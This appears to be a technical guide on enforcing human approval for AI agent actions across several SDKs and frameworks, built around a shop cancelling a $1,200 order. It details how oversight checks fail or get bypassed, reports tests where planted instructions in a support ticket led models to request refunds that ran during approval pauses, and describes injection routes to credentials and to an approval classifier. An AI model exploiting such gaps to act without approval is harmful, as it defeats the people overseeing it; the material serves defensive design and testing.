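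The developer creates an approval pause by marking a tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the tool. The run returns the pending calls and a saved state. The application approves or rejects each call, then resumes the same run from that state. Approval pauses also work for tools that belong to agents further down the chain, so they don't have the gap that input and output guardrails have.

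OpenAI's example uses a tool called `cancel_order`. The sample code prints the name of each pending call and then approves it without asking anyone. That is enough to demonstrate the feature, but if a shop copied the code, the approval pause would not block any calls.

The guide to guardrails does not specify what happens when a guardrail's code crashes. The shop should find out by deliberately crashing a guardrail in a test. An approval pause is less exposed to this problem because the tool waits for a decision even if no checking code has run.

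### The $1,200 order in both SDKs

The shop's rule takes only a few lines in either SDK. This simplified code uses a hook for Claude and an approval pause for OpenAI:

```
# Claude Agent SDK: hook before each call to cancel_order
amount = order_system.amount(call.order_number)
if amount > 500: return "ask"
return "allow"

# OpenAI Agents SDK: cancel_order always needs approval
result = run(agent, request)
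while result has pending calls:
    for each call in result.pending_calls:
        amount = order_system.amount(call.order_number)
        if amount <= 500 or employee_agrees(call):
            approve(call)
        else:
            reject(call)
    result = run(agent, result.state)
```

In the Claude version, the hook allows the $40 and $90 cancellations. For the third order it returns `ask`, so the approval callback shows the order to the employee. In the OpenAI version, all three calls pause. The shop's code then approves the two small ones and prompts the employee to decide on the third.

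These versions differ in what happens when the lookup fails. In the OpenAI version, the tool can't run until the code after the lookup approves it, so a crash leaves the cancellation pending. In the Claude version, if the hook crashes, the permission rules determine whether the tool runs. The shop can get the safer behaviour from Claude by adding an ask rule for `cancel_order` and moving the lookup into the approval callback. Every cancellation then goes to the callback, even in `bypassPermissions` mode. The rule is in a settings file, though, so a developer who chooses which settings files to load has to include that one.

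Both SDKs let an approval request wait overnight for an employee. With OpenAI's, the shop stores the run's state and resumes the run in the morning. With Anthropic's, the approval callback can wait indefinitely, but the process has to keep running. For longer waits, Anthropic recommends a hook that returns `defer`.

`defer` works only when Claude makes a single tool call in the turn. If Claude makes all three cancellation calls at once, Claude Code ignores the `defer` and sends the call through the normal permission steps. With an allow rule for the tool, the agent would cancel the $1,200 order overnight, even though the hook was meant to hold it for the employee. With an ask rule, the call would go to the approval callback and wait there.

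An advantage of `defer`, when it works, is that the hook reruns when the session resumes, so it can look up the order again to see whether it has shipped. In the OpenAI version, the shop should put that second lookup inside the `cancel_order` function, which runs only after approval.

The SDKs support the remaining checks from the pseudocode unevenly. In the Claude SDK, a PostToolUse hook can remove a planted instruction from a customer's note before the note reaches Claude. A shell-command hook that runs before compaction can add instructions for the summary, such as one to keep the $500 rule. OpenAI's tool guardrails can replace a suspicious result with a refusal, but no OpenAI guardrail runs at compaction.

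### Where the record goes

By default, OpenAI's SDK traces model calls, tool calls and their outputs, handoffs and guardrails, and the developer can read the traces in a dashboard on OpenAI's platform. According to OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK*, tracing uses the same OpenAI key as the model calls unless the developer sets a separate one. With the default settings, OpenAI would therefore receive the order numbers, the amounts and any customer notes that the search tool returned.

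OpenAI would receive most of this anyway if the shop used one of its models. But OpenAI describes the SDK as compatible with more than 100 other models. A shop that ran another company's model and still had an OpenAI key configured could be sending OpenAI a detailed record of its agent.

The developer can turn tracing off or send the traces elsewhere. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* (2026) explains how to export them to its monitoring service through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Developers can also keep sensitive content out of traces. The release notes in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.0* include "safer redaction" of MCP outputs for developers who have switched off sensitive tracing, which suggests that earlier versions could let some of that content through.

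An auditor could compare the shop's log with a copy of the trace on OpenAI's servers, but that copy may not exist because the shop can disable tracing with one line of code.

Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the machine that runs it and, by default, deletes them after 30 days. If an auditor asked about an order six weeks later, the shop would have no transcript to show unless it had made its own copy. Hooks make such a copy fairly easy to build because the events before and after a tool call carry the same identifier, so a logging hook can match each request with its result.

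### Depending on the SDK's author

An SDK's maintainer can change what a hook or guardrail does even if the developer's code stays the same. Anthropic notes many such changes in its documentation. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* and the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* record others in OpenAI's Python SDK. The table lists five that affect oversight.

| Version | Earlier behaviour | New behaviour |
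|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.208 | A tool call could proceed if the user interrupted while a hook was still deciding | Claude Code cancels the call |
| Claude Code 2.1.273 | If one hook at the end of a run timed out, the decisions of the others no longer counted | The other decisions still count |
| Claude Code 2.1.314 | A hook on Bash did not run for shell commands that Claude started with its Monitor tool | The hook runs and can deny them |
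| OpenAI SDK 0.8.0 | If a local MCP tool failed, the whole run failed | By default, the model can receive the error and carry on |
| OpenAI SDK 0.14.1 | In streamed runs, tools could keep running after an input guardrail had triggered | The SDK stops them |

Four of the five changes closed a gap, so the danger with those is staying on an old version. The exception, version 0.8.0, made the SDK more likely to continue after a failure. If the shop had relied on a failed lookup to end the run, it would have had to change a setting to keep that behaviour.

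The documented order of the permission steps has also changed. In Anthropic's *SDK Permissions*, an earlier guide, allow rules come before ask rules. Now ask rules come first. If the shop had both kinds of rule for `cancel_order`, the old sequence would have approved the $1,200 cancellation automatically, while the new one would trigger a request for approval. The SDK's behavior may not have changed, but a developer who followed the old guide would still have expected the wrong result.

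A developer can pin an SDK to one version, which keeps its behaviour stable but also preserves its faults and soon leaves the developer behind. OpenAI's Python SDK went from version 0.24.0 on 15 October 2026 to 0.26.0 on 24 November, and under its numbering system each of those steps may include breaking changes. It is better to upgrade regularly and run a few tests each time. The shop could have the agent propose the $1,200 cancellation with the check working, then crashing, then hanging. It should also log the SDK version, because an auditor can't tell what a hook would have done without knowing which version ran it.

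If a developer sets `onFailure` to "block" and the installed Claude Code is too old to support it, the session fails at startup with an error. This is better than ignoring the setting, which the developer might not discover until a hook crashed.

A missing event is harder to work around. The shop's own loop checked the full prompt before every model call to confirm that the $500 rule was still there. Claude Code has no event that gives a hook the full prompt before each call, although hooks can check each user message and add text to the conversation. In the TypeScript version of the SDK, a developer can register callbacks for the start and end of a session, but in the Python version they have to use shell commands in a settings file.

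OpenAI's guardrails don't cover the full prompt either, but its SDK lets the developer replace the client, the code that sends requests to the model. A custom client could check every request for the $500 rule and refuse to send any that lacked it.

If no workaround exists, the developer has to change the SDK, which the licence must permit. OpenAI (2026) publishes its SDK under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy and modify the code. The shop could add an event for the full prompt to its own copy. It would then have to reapply the change to each new version, because OpenAI takes bug reports and feature requests from the public but accepts code only from collaborators it has listed.

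The Claude Agent SDK is only partly open. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the Python SDK's repository under the MIT licence. But that package mostly controls Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Claude Agent SDK for Python* says it comes with a copy of Claude Code. The loop, the events and the permission steps are in Claude Code, which Anthropic keeps under its own standard terms. A developer can change the open part freely or point it at a different version of Claude Code, but only Anthropic can add new events.

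## What do orchestration frameworks add?

An orchestration framework lets the shop divide the task into steps that use different models. One step could find the duplicate orders with an OpenAI model, another could compare the amounts using ordinary code, and a third could write to the customers with Claude. The framework passes data between steps, and the developer can put a check between one step and the next.

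LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, represents a task as a graph. Its nodes are the steps, usually plain functions, and its edges determine which node runs next. The nodes read and write shared data called the state. Nodes due at the same time are grouped into a stage called a super-step, in which they may run in parallel.

### The $1,200 order as a graph

In simplified code, the shop's approval takes two nodes:

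```
# find_duplicates -> cancel_small -> ask -> cancel_large -> report

def ask(state):
    answer = interrupt("Cancel the $1,200 order?")
    return {approved: answer}

def cancel_large(state):
    if state.approved and order_system.not_shipped(state.large_order):
        order_system.cancel(state.large_order)
```

When `ask` calls `interrupt`, LangGraph saves the state, passes the question to the shop's application and waits indefinitely. The application shows the employee the question, then sends back her answer with the run's thread ID, which LangGraph uses to find the saved state. `interrupt` returns her answer, and the graph moves on to `cancel_large`. That node looks up the order again because LangChain advises developers to re-read outside data after a long pause.

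The process can shut down overnight if the state is in a proper database, whereas with the Claude SDK's approval callback it has to keep running. The order of the nodes also enforces the rule, as long as no other node has access to the cancellation tool. Whatever the model proposes, `cancel_large` can't start before `ask` has finished.

LangGraph pauses a node by raising an exception when the node calls `interrupt`. Programmers often write code that catches every error, and if that code wraps `interrupt`, the exception never reaches LangGraph and the node doesn't pause. The employee doesn't get the question, and what happens to the order depends on the error handler.

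### What LangGraph saves

LangGraph saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the state, at every super-step. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, each one holds the state's values, the nodes due to run next, the latest node outputs, a step number, the time and any pending pause. The shop can list a run's checkpoints and find the one where the run paused for the $1,200 order. If someone edits the state by hand, LangGraph adds a new checkpoint marked as an update and keeps the original, so an auditor can search for edits. But the shop controls the database, so it could change the records there directly.

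A checkpoint contains only what the nodes put into the state, so it is not a complete session log. If `cancel_large` cancels the order and returns nothing, the checkpoint won't contain the order system's confirmation. The developer has to write tool calls and results into the state or log them separately.

The developer also chooses when LangGraph writes to the database:

- `exit` saves only when the graph finishes, fails or pauses. If the process crashed after cancelling the $40 order, the intermediate steps would be lost.
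- `async` saves while the next step runs, with a small risk of losing a checkpoint in a crash.
- `sync` saves before the next step starts, which is slower but suits a graph that cancels orders.

An investigator can restart a run from an old checkpoint. LangGraph skips the nodes before the checkpoint and runs the later ones again, including their model calls and requests to other systems. Replaying the shop's run from the start would cancel the small orders again, so the investigator should first connect the graph to a test copy of the order system.

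### Why an action can run twice

When the employee answers, LangGraph does not continue from the line where it paused. It restarts the whole node. This makes no difference to `ask`, which does nothing before the pause, but suppose a programmer had put everything in one node and added refunds:

```
def handle_orders(state):
    refund(state.small_orders)              # $40 and $90
    if interrupt("Cancel the $1,200 order?"):
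        order_system.cancel(state.large_order)
```

The shop would pay $130 before the pause and another $130 after the employee answered, even if she refused. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node. They can also make the action idempotent, so that repeating it changes nothing. For example, the payment service could accept only one refund per order number. Idempotence is the most reliable fix because a node can also crash after paying a refund but before finishing, and without idempotence a retry would pay it again.

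When one node pauses several times, an approval can also go to the wrong order, because LangGraph matches answers to pauses by position. Suppose a node fetches the large orders and asks about each in turn, starting with one for $1,200. The employee approves it, and the node restarts and fetches the list again. If a $900 order now comes first, LangGraph applies the approval to that order instead. The shop can prevent this by saving the list in an earlier node, so that its sequence never changes.

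### Checks around model and tool calls

A graph with fixed steps suits a known procedure. For more open-ended tasks, LangChain provides a ready-made agent loop that runs as a graph. Developers attach middleware, which is code that runs before or after a step of the loop. Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to Microsoft's AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, also uses middleware, and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) uses callbacks for much the same purpose.

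| | LangChain | Microsoft Agent Framework | Google ADK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around a whole run | Before-agent and after-agent hooks | Agent middleware | Before-agent and after-agent callbacks |
| Around each model call | Before-model and after-model hooks | Chat middleware | Before-model and after-model callbacks |
| Around each tool call | Approval middleware, or a pause inside the tool | Function middleware | Before-tool and after-tool callbacks |
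| How a check can stop a tool call | It pauses the run for a decision | It doesn't pass the call on | It returns a substitute result |

The checks around model calls can inspect the full prompt, which Claude Code's hooks can't. According to Microsoft's *Agent Middleware*, chat middleware receives the messages for every call, including calls that return tool results to the model. The shop could therefore check before each call that the $500 rule is still in the prompt. ADK's before-model callback allows the same check and can skip the model call if the rule is missing.

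LangChain's approval middleware takes a list of tools and a setting for each, such as pausing for review or approving automatically. By default, it pauses once per model turn, and the reviewer returns decisions as an ordered list. Newer versions can also pause once per tool call and tie each decision to an identifier. This option is better for the shop, because a mistake in the list's order could approve the wrong cancellation.

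In the .NET version of Microsoft's framework, function middleware can end the tool loop early, but this may leave a tool call without a result in the history and make the conversation unusable. Returning a refusal as the tool's result avoids this problem.

In ADK's Python version, a developer can attach several callbacks to the same point. ADK runs them in order and stops at the first one that returns a result. An example in ADK's *Types of Callbacks* lists a policy check and then a logger. If the policy check blocks a request, the logger never runs, so the log omits blocked requests, which are probably the ones an auditor most wants. The logger should come first so that it records those requests too.

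Developers who move checks between frameworks also have to watch for different conventions. An empty result from a Claude hook changes nothing, but in ADK's Python version, a before-tool callback that returns an empty dictionary skips the tool.

An ADK callback belongs to one agent, so if a colleague adds a second agent to the shop's program, the $500 check doesn't cover it automatically. For security rules, ADK's *Callbacks* recommends plugins instead because they are more modular and flexible.

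### When a step contains another agent

These checks work only on the parts of the loop that the framework runs itself. If the shop puts one of LangChain's own agents inside a larger graph, LangChain confirms that all its middleware keeps running. If the shop puts a Claude SDK agent inside a node, LangGraph runs a single function and gets back whatever that function returns:

```
check -> ( SDK agent: search, cancel $40, cancel $90, cancel $1,200 ) -> check
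```

The check on the left receives the employee's request, and the one on the right receives a message that all three orders are cancelled, when it is too late to ask for approval. The checkpoint doesn't contain the individual calls either, unless the developer copies them into the state. The shop can add the SDK's own hooks inside the node, but it then has to maintain two sets of checks that fail in different ways. With a hosted agent, the shop can add only what the provider offers.

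Microsoft and Google document similar limits. In .NET, Microsoft's function middleware works only with agents that use a particular framework component to run their tool calls. In Google's ADK, only agents that call a model directly have model and tool callbacks. Agents that merely run other agents in sequence, in parallel or in a loop have callbacks only for the start and end of their run. If one ADK agent uses another as a tool, the outer agent's tool callbacks run before and after the whole call. They could stop the order agent from starting, but the developer would have to put a callback on the order agent itself to single out the third cancellation.

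Nesting also makes the restart problem worse. Suppose a node runs an SDK agent and then pauses for the employee to approve the result. When she answers, the node restarts and runs the agent again. A model's output can vary between runs, so her approval could apply to actions she never reviewed. To prevent this, the approval needs to be in a separate node from the agent.

A better design gives the nested agent only the search tool and has it return a list of proposed cancellations. A later node holds the cancellation tool and applies the $500 rule. The framework can then check every cancellation, although the agent can no longer react if one fails halfway through.

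### Does an approval pause stop everything?

The employee might assume that nothing happens while she is deciding. In *Stop Means Stop*, independent researcher Khan (2026) tested this assumption on six open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's SDK. Khan wrote a minimal program for each failure, without an AI model, and defined what would count as a failure before running it. A tool's action was just a log entry, which showed whether it happened before or after a pause, rejection, cancellation or timeout. Khan repeated the tests in at least three separate environments and got identical results.

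| | LangGraph | LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.2.7 | 1.4.7 | 0.14.23 | 1.10.0 | 0.17.7 | 1.15.1 |
| Another branch acts during an approval pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No such pause |
| An action before the pause runs twice | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not tested |
| An action takes effect after cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
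| An action takes effect after a reported timeout | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but the report comes late |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so there was no pre-action pause to test. In all five frameworks that can pause before an action, the pause stopped only its own branch, and a parallel branch kept running. In the shop, a refund node might run in parallel with `ask`, so the refund could already have gone out by the time the employee refuses to cancel the $1,200 order.

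Cancellation results depend on how a tool runs. In the Python frameworks, the late actions came from tools on a separate thread, which kept working after the program reported that the run had stopped. Timeouts varied more. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which sensibly avoids the problem.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated graphs in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same super-step as the pause ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed after the approval did, nor did any of the 331 on parallel branches that were due in a later super-step. The shop's graph is therefore safe on this point, because `cancel_large` comes after `ask`, but an action that the developer schedules in the same super-step as the approval would run without waiting for it.

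The same situation can arise in OpenAI's SDK when the model calls several tools in one turn. If cancellations need approval but refunds don't, a refund called in the same turn as a cancellation runs while the cancellation waits.

#### How often it happens with real models

Khan then measured how often models request a consequential action together with a harmless one, running ten purpose-written tasks 100 times each. GPT-4o did this in 14 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent.

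For the next test, Khan connected live models to an unmodified copy of LangGraph and used three tasks that tend to produce this pattern. The graph had the approval on one branch and the action on another.

| Model | Runs in which the action happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

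Whenever a model made the risky combination of requests, the action went ahead. Khan acknowledges that this follows from the layout of the graph, so the model affects only how often the combination occurs. With GPT-4o, Khan found the same pattern in LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300). Faster reviewers wouldn't prevent this. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection, a gap that came from the delay in the script.

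A typical deployment should expect much lower rates than these. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information first and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 turns with a consequential action also included a harmless lookup, though GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such turns.

Some tasks make the problem much more likely. When a task called for two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause the problem. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, and the four models tested requested the refund alongside other calls in 121 of 400 runs. LangGraph issued the refund during the pause in all 121 runs.

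The models are no longer current, so the rates may differ today. The frameworks' behaviour doesn't depend on the model, but it may have changed in newer versions. OpenAI's SDK, for example, has moved from the tested 0.17.7 to 0.26.0.

#### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that every tool must ask before acting. The tool sends an identifier for the run, a key for the action (such as "refund" plus the order number) and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate follows four rules:

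1. Hold an action that needs approval until someone decides.
2. Keep refusing an action after a rejection.
3. Release the same action only once per run.
4. Refuse everything from a cancelled run.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs acted during the pause. SoundGate also blocked every failure that Khan found in the six frameworks, including the repeated actions. The connecting code is 22 lines of Python and doesn't change the framework. In 20 τ-bench episodes with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate actions, adding about one millisecond to each. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that the gate interferes with normal work.

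SoundGate immediately releases any action that the developer hasn't marked as needing approval, even during a pause, so it would hold the shop's refund only if somebody had marked refunds. Much of the improvement therefore comes from attaching the approval to the action instead of to a place in the graph. A developer can get part of this benefit without SoundGate by putting `interrupt` inside the refund tool, before the payment.

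Every tool also has to go through SoundGate. If a programmer forgets to connect one, it runs without approval unless the operating system blocks its network access. Khan's formal proofs cover a model of SoundGate's core logic, but not this kind of mistake. SoundGate can't undo an action it has released or check whether the employee made a good decision.

Switching to a more durable engine solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system for long-running workflows that saves the result of each completed action. Temporal didn't repeat completed actions after a restart, but a parallel action still ran while an approval was pending. Temporal doesn't guarantee that a pending approval will block parallel actions.

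LangGraph's `sync` mode has a related fault, which Khan reported to its maintainers. If the process crashes while saving a checkpoint, LangGraph may repeat a finished node on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the fault. The shop should therefore make its refunds idempotent even with `sync`.

### Are frameworks neutral ground?

A framework lets a developer write one policy for models from several providers. The $500 rule needed different code in each SDK, but in LangGraph the shop could use the same `ask` node with either model.

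Open code also helps outsiders. Khan could run all six frameworks on an ordinary computer without a provider's permission or an account, and others can repeat the tests. Khan could not test closed hosted platforms this way because they have no local program to examine. For an auditor who wants to check whether "pause" actually pauses the agent, the ability to run such tests is probably the strongest argument for an open framework.

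The records are fairly portable too. LangGraph can save checkpoints in several kinds of database, including SQLite and Postgres, so the shop can keep them as long as it likes and give an auditor a copy. But LangGraph has its own structure for these records, so an auditor would have to translate them to compare them with another framework's.

The framework still depends on what each provider's interface exposes. Like the shop's own loop, it can't read a provider's system message or withheld reasoning, and it normally can't block calls to hosted tools. Because interfaces differ, a single policy will have different gaps with different providers, and the shop should test it separately with each one.

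Even the route to a model can change how an agent behaves. Khan first reached all the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. There, Llama 3.3 70B almost never requested a consequential action together with a harmless one. Through another company, Together AI, it did so in 8 per cent of usable runs, and in 57 of 63 on one task. A developer who tested only through OpenRouter would have concluded that Llama was safe from this problem, although on that task it was the most exposed model in the study. The shop should run its tests through the route its agent will use.

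## What can the developer still check when the provider runs the loop?

In the loops described so far, the harness usually runs on the developer's side. A provider can also run a tool in the middle of a request, which takes over part of the loop, or run the whole agent as a service. The developer then depends on the provider's checks, except for work that still happens on the developer's own machines.

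### Hosted tools inside an ordinary request

Open Responses' *Specification*, an open standard that adapts OpenAI's interface for use with several providers, distinguishes function calls from calls to hosted tools, such as OpenAI's file search. The server returns a function call to the developer, who runs the function and sends the output back in a second request. When the model calls a hosted tool, the server runs the tool and calls the model again with the result, so one request can contain many passes of the loop before the developer gets anything to check.

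An MCP tool runs on an outside server, which may belong to the developer. But the provider's server contacts that server directly, so control doesn't have to return to the developer first. If the shop's order system has an MCP server, a cancellation can go from the provider to the order system without passing through the shop's application.

| | Function call | MCP tool | Hosted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
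| Where the tool's code runs | With the developer | On an outside server | With the provider |
| Who sends the call to the tool | Developer | Provider | Provider |
| Does control return to the developer first? | Yes | Only if the call needs approval | Normally not |

The developer can set some limits before the request starts. The standard's `allowed_tools` setting lists the tools the model may call, and the server must reject calls to any others. The shop could allow only the search tool in its first request and add the cancellation tool in a second, after an employee has reviewed the orders. But the list can't restrict a tool's arguments, so it can't allow the $40 cancellation and forbid the $1,200 one. Another setting makes an oversized request fail instead of letting the server drop older text, which might include the $500 rule.

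Afterwards, the developer gets what Open Responses calls a receipt. It should contain at least how the model called the tool, whether the call succeeded and what came back. Each provider may define its own types of receipt, and the standard suggests that programs can ignore types they don't recognise. A logging program that did this could leave calls to a new hosted tool out of the shop's records, so it should store unfamiliar receipts unchanged.

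### Approval settings for MCP calls

OpenAI lets the developer choose whether calls to MCP tools run automatically or need explicit approval. Approval is the default, according to a guide from Apache ShardingSphere, an open-source database project. The guide recommends keeping that setting for tools that write data. When a call needs approval, OpenAI's server returns the tool's name and arguments and waits for the developer's code to answer in another request. The shop's code can look up the amount at that point, much as it would for a function call, but OpenAI's server then makes the call.

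The developer can also list tools that always or never need approval, or select tools by whether the MCP server labels them as read-only. Whoever runs the MCP server sets this label. If they wrongly marked `cancel_order` as read-only, a rule that exempts read-only tools would let the $1,200 cancellation run without approval. Listing the exempt tools by name is safer.

In *Response API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that an empty "never" list switched off all approval requests, though the user had expected it to exempt nothing. This is a single report and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since, but the shop should test that case because a program that builds the list automatically could easily produce an empty one.

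### How Claude Managed Agents is built

In a hosted agent, the provider runs every pass of the loop. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes one example, in which the developer first defines an agent (its model, instructions and tools) and an environment where its commands run. The developer then starts a session, which is one run of the agent, and exchanges events with it. An event can be a message, a tool call, a result or a change of status.

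Anthropic originally put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in one container, so code written by Claude ran next to the credentials. An attacker only had to plant an instruction that persuaded Claude to read the credentials, and could then have used them to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic has since split the three parts into separate services, and code in the sandbox can no longer reach the credentials.

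The split also helps with record-keeping. The harness writes each event to an append-only log outside itself, so if it crashes, a new harness reads the log and continues from the last event. Older events remain in the log after compaction, and the developer can fetch them.

Even a complete log doesn't show what Claude received in a given call, because the harness can select and rearrange events before building the prompt. The shop could find the $500 rule in the log and not know whether it was still in the prompt when Claude proposed the third cancellation.

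Failures can also be hard to interpret from events alone. In the original design, Anthropic's engineers could see only the event stream, where a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. The current service sends typed errors, which should help. If a container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which may retry it. The retry could rerun a script that had already cancelled two orders, so the script's actions should be safe to repeat.

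### What the event stream lets the developer do

Anthropic's *Reference* lists the events that each side can send. The table maps them to the seven points in the loop for an agent that runs entirely on Anthropic's side.

| Point in the loop | What the developer can see | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Context going in | Their own messages and the earlier events, but not the finished prompt | Add a message and, with some models, system-level instructions |
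| Model output | Claude's messages, except withheld parts, and a signal that it is thinking | Interrupt the agent |
| Proposed tool call | The tool's name and input, and the outcome of the permission check | Approve or deny it, if the policy asks |
| Execution | Nothing until the result arrives, unless it is the developer's own tool | Run custom tools in their own application |
| Returned result | The result | Change it only for custom tools |
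| Compaction | A notice that it has happened | Restate important rules afterwards |
| Stopping or handing over | The reason for stopping, and messages between agents | Send the agent back to work |

The hosted service sends a notice only after compaction has replaced the history, whereas the Claude Agent SDK has a hook that runs before compaction. The shop could then include the $500 rule in its next message, but Claude might make several calls before that message arrives.

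An interrupt is also an unreliable way to stop a particular action. If a tool runs automatically, the command may finish before the shop's program can read the event and respond. An interrupt also doesn't stop workflow runs, which are larger jobs that an agent can divide among several threads. To hold the $1,200 cancellation reliably, the shop needs a check that makes the service wait.

The developer can also define an outcome for the agent to pursue. The service then evaluates the agent's work and can start another cycle if the work needs revision. For the shop, the outcome might be three confirmations from the order system. This resembles `check_ending` in the shop's own loop, except that Anthropic's service does the evaluating. The shop can also check the order system itself, since that system has the definitive record.

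### The three permission policies

A permission policy determines what happens when Claude calls one of the built-in tools or an MCP tool. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three:

- `always_allow` runs the call without asking.
- `always_ask` pauses until the developer's application allows or denies the call.
- `auto` lets Anthropic's server decide whether to run the call, deny it or pause for approval.

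The built-in tools, which include the shell, default to `always_allow`. MCP tools default to `always_ask`, so that a new tool on an MCP server can't run without approval. The developer can set a policy for a whole group of tools and override it for individual ones.

The default should be to require approval, with exceptions for tools that can run without it. Suppose the shop set its MCP tools to `always_allow` and required approval only for `cancel_order`. If the order system's programmers later renamed the tool `cancel_orders`, the exception would no longer match, and cancellations would run without approval. With `always_ask` as the default and an exception for the search tool, calls to the renamed tool would still wait for approval.

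A policy change applies only to new sessions. If the shop discovers on Tuesday that cancellations are running without approval, correcting the agent's settings won't protect a session that began on Monday. The shop has to stop that session and start another.

#### Using `always_ask` as a hook

The answer to an `always_ask` request can come from a program. The shop can therefore use the policy like a blocking hook:

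```
for each event in session_events:
    if event is a tool call and event.permission is "ask":
        if event.tool is cancel_order:
            amount = order_system.amount(event.order_number)
            if amount <= 500 or employee_agrees(event):
                confirm(event.id, "allow")
            else:
                confirm(event.id, "deny", "Employee refused")
        else:
            ask_person(event)
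```

If this program crashes during the lookup, the call keeps waiting, so the check fails closed. An SDK hook doesn't always do that. But the program can only allow or deny a call, so if the arguments are wrong, the shop has to deny it, explain the problem and let Claude propose a new call.

If another part of the session is still working, the session can stay in its running state while one call waits for approval. A program that waits for the whole session to become idle may miss the request, so it should respond to the tool-call event instead. As in the frameworks that Khan tested, other work can continue while the employee decides, so refunds would need their own approval.

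#### When Anthropic's server decides

Under `auto`, the server evaluates each call based on the tool, its input, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. If the server classifies a call as high-risk, Claude gets an error and the session continues. The service rejects any attempt by the developer to override the denial and approve the call. Tools use `auto` only if the developer turns it on, so the developer could choose a different policy for the next session.

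The event for a denied call carries the code `high_risk`. If the server can't decide, the code is `indeterminate` and the call pauses for approval. The developer can use these codes to count denials, but they don't explain them. OpenAI published a miss rate for Auto-review, but Anthropic's guide to `auto` doesn't include one, so the shop would have to measure it with its own test cases.

The server takes the user's intent from the messages that the developer's application sends, not from tool results, web pages or messages between agents. This is a sensible defence against planted instructions. But if the shop forwards a customer's chat messages in the same way, they also count as the user's intent. A customer who wrote "the manager has approved this cancellation" could make the server more likely to allow it. Anthropic recommends `always_ask` for any tool that the customer shouldn't be able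 to use without review.

The `auto` policy isn't a good substitute for a rule that enforces the shop's $500 limit. The server might classify a $1,200 cancellation as ordinary because the employee asked for it, or deny a $40 one because it can't be undone. `auto` is better suited to varied work such as shell commands, where nobody can list all the safe cases in advance.

### The $1,200 cancellation three ways

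The shop can give its hosted agent access to the order system in three ways, and the choice matters more than any single permission setting.

When `cancel_order` is a custom tool, it runs in the shop's application. Claude requests the cancellation, the service sends the shop an event, and the session waits for a result. The shop looks up the amount, asks the employee, confirms that the order hasn't shipped and cancels it with its own key. It can also clean the confirmation before returning it. Anthropic's permission policies don't apply to custom tools, so the shop has to write these checks and log the decisions itself. The shop in effect regains control of the part of the loop from `check_call` to `check_result`.

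If `cancel_order` is an MCP tool, it runs on the order system's MCP server, and Anthropic contacts that server through a proxy that adds the credentials. By default, the service pauses each call, so the program above can approve the first two cancellations and show the third to the employee. The shop can't run its own code between her approval and the call, so the order system has to check again whether the order has shipped. The result goes to Claude before the shop's application can remove anything from it.

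If the agent cancels the orders with a shell command, it runs a script that contacts the order system from the sandbox. Under the default policy, the script runs without approval. Even with `always_ask`, the event might show only the script's name, so the employee would have to open the script to find the order numbers.

| | Custom tool | MCP tool | Shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the cancellation | The shop's application | The order system's MCP server | The sandbox |
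| Default | The shop decides | Wait for approval | Run automatically |
| What the shop can check beforehand | The order number and amount | The order number and amount | Nothing by default |
| Can the shop clean the result? | Yes | Only on the MCP server | Not in Anthropic's sandbox |
| If the shop's checking program is down | The order stays open | The order stays open | The cancellation goes ahead |

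The script still needs to log in to the order system. Anthropic keeps stored credentials out of the sandbox, which would stop many such scripts. But Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* that a proxy can attach credentials to supported API calls as well as to MCP calls, so a script might be able to use a key that it can't read. The $500 limit on the agent's key is again a useful backup, and the shop should also leave the order system off the list of hosts the sandbox can contact.

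The shop could also replace the built-in shell with a custom tool that runs commands. *Claude Managed Agents*, by the sandbox vendor NodeOps, describes this arrangement. Claude sends a command to the developer's program, which runs it in a separate sandbox and returns the output. Every command passes through code that can block it. But the program still has to determine what a script will do, so a dedicated cancellation tool remains easier to check.

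The custom tool is the best choice for this task because it lets the shop check the amount exactly and keep the key. MCP is reasonable if several agents share the order system, as long as cancellations always need approval. The task doesn't require a shell, so the shop can disable it.

### What moves back with a self-hosted sandbox

Since May 2026, developers have been able to keep Anthropic's loop but run the sandbox themselves. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, Anthropic places each session in a queue. A program on the developer's machine, called a worker, claims the session, runs each tool call and sends back the result. Claude, the harness, the session log and context management stay on Anthropic's side, so compaction works as before.

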